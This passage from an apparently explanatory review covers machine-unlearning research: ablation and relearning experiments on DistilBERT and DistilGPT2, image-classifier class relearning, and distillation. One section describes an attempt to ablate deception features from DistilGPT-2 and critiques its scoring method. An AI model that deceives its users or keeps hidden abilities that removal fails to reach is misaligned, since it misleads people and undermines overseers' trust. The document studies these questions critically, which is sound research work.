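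Some newer methods resist this kind of recovery. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by its method, JensUn++, did not resurface after training on retained data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows that accuracy on the forget set after unlearning does not measure this resistance. Two methods left that accuracy almost identical, but more knowledge came back after one than after the other.

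### Relearning from the removed material

If a model is retrained on the removed material, its recovery alone shows very little. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, then retrained the models on the same task. The score of one model, DistilBERT, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and returned to 0.915 after two passes through the data.

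Lo and colleagues described this as rapid recovery, but the original training had taken only three passes, and a model that had never learned the task might have done almost as well after two passes. They also compared targeted with random removal in another model, DistilGPT2. Removing the place-name neurons lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing as many random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The chosen neurons mattered less to the task than random ones, so DistilGPT2's recovery is weak evidence of whether the model can relearn a concept after losing it.

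In DistilBERT, the neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer before the removal and in an earlier one after retraining. The neurons that took over this role had often responded to similar concepts before. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", among other words, and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". This neuron gave the model a useful starting point for relearning place names, though it had not duplicated the removed neurons.

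### Ten rounds of removing deception

Researchers can also alternate removal and retraining. In *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), Kapelko did this ten times in an attempt to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. Deception here meant producing a false statement when the prompt asked for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find features in two of the model's layers. Each feature received a score:

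score = highest activity on false statements / (average activity on true statements + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In each round, Kapelko ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, with a limit on how much perplexity could rise. He then trained the model for five passes on the false statements alone. The deception score fell sharply after each ablation and recovered during training, often above its earlier level. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten rounds, so the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 27 per cent.

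Kapelko concluded that deception is distributed through the model and entangled with its general language ability. The score is too weak to support this, because it divides a maximum by an average. Suppose a feature has an activity of 5 on one word in a hundred and 0 on the rest, equally often in true and false statements. It carries no information about deception, yet it scores 100 (5 ÷ 0.05). A feature that always has an activity of 2 on false statements and 1 on true ones separates them perfectly but scores only 2. The method therefore favours features that are rarely active, whether or not they are related to deception.

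The score measures internal activity rather than how often the model produces falsehoods. Even a good measure would likely recover after the model was trained on 1,000 examples of the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used a backup, rebuilt the behaviour from related features or learned it from the new data.

The rise in perplexity also cannot be attributed to the ablations. Most of it occurred during the training phases, and 50 passes through the same 1,000 sentences could make a small model worse at ordinary text without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledged that ablating random features would have been a useful control. Training an intact model on the same false statements would have been another.

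A model this small has also learned little about what is true, so its false statements may be closer to imitation than to deception. The experiment suggests that a low score immediately after ablation may not last through further training, but it is very weak evidence about whether developers could remove deception from a large model that has learned the truth and misrepresents it.

### What a never-trained model adds

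Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, because a model with an intact copy would need to learn only how to reach it. But a model can also relearn quickly because it has kept related features, like DistilBERT's neuron for "Egyptian", or because the material is easy for any model to learn. Slow relearning is ambiguous too, since broad damage can slow all learning. Deeb and Roger pointed out that the number of training steps needed to relearn something means little without a baseline.

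The best baseline is a model with the same design, trained the same way but without the removed material. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, used such a baseline to test image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class. They adjusted only the final layer, using artificial data rather than real images, so that the network would assign the missing class to some inputs it was unsure about. The table gives average accuracy on the missing class before and after this adjustment, for sets of photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

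| Network | 10 classes (%) | 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 0.0 and 32.7 | 0.0 and 46.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 0.0 and 32.0 | 0.1 and 33.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 and 33.2 | 1.0 and 75.0 |
| SalUn | 8.4 and 80.9 | 0.0 and 35.7 |
| DELETE | 0.0 and 95.2 | 0.0 and 61.4 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 and 96.2 | 0.0 and 97.1 |

The never-trained network "recovered" a class it had never seen, presumably because features learned from other classes also distinguish the new one. SCRUB's rise from 0 to 33.2 per cent on the 10-class set is almost the same as this baseline, so it is little evidence that knowledge survived. On the 100-class set, SCRUB's recovery was 28 points above the baseline, so the same method can appear to remove knowledge thoroughly on one task but only superficially on another.

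*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) made a similar comparison for relearning speed in language models. The researchers took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned it. The two then behaved alike, but the first relearned the removed material much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, relearned at about the same speed as the model that had never learned the material. The difference must come from something left in the first model's weights.

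That remnant does not have to be a complete copy. A comparison with a never-trained model can show that earlier exposure gave a network an advantage, but the advantage could come from an intact backup component, fragments of the knowledge or weights that are a good starting point. If the network recovers the knowledge when retrained without the removed material, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment, fewer explanations are possible because the training cannot supply what is missing. Researchers would still need to find the components responsible and ablate them to identify a backup.

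For large language models, producing a version never trained on the removed knowledge would require a second pretraining run, which is usually too expensive. Researchers therefore often use small models, or they fine-tune a model on invented facts and use the original model as the baseline. But Deeb and Roger found that facts added by fine-tuning were the easiest to remove, so the cleanest comparisons may come from the cases where unlearning works best.
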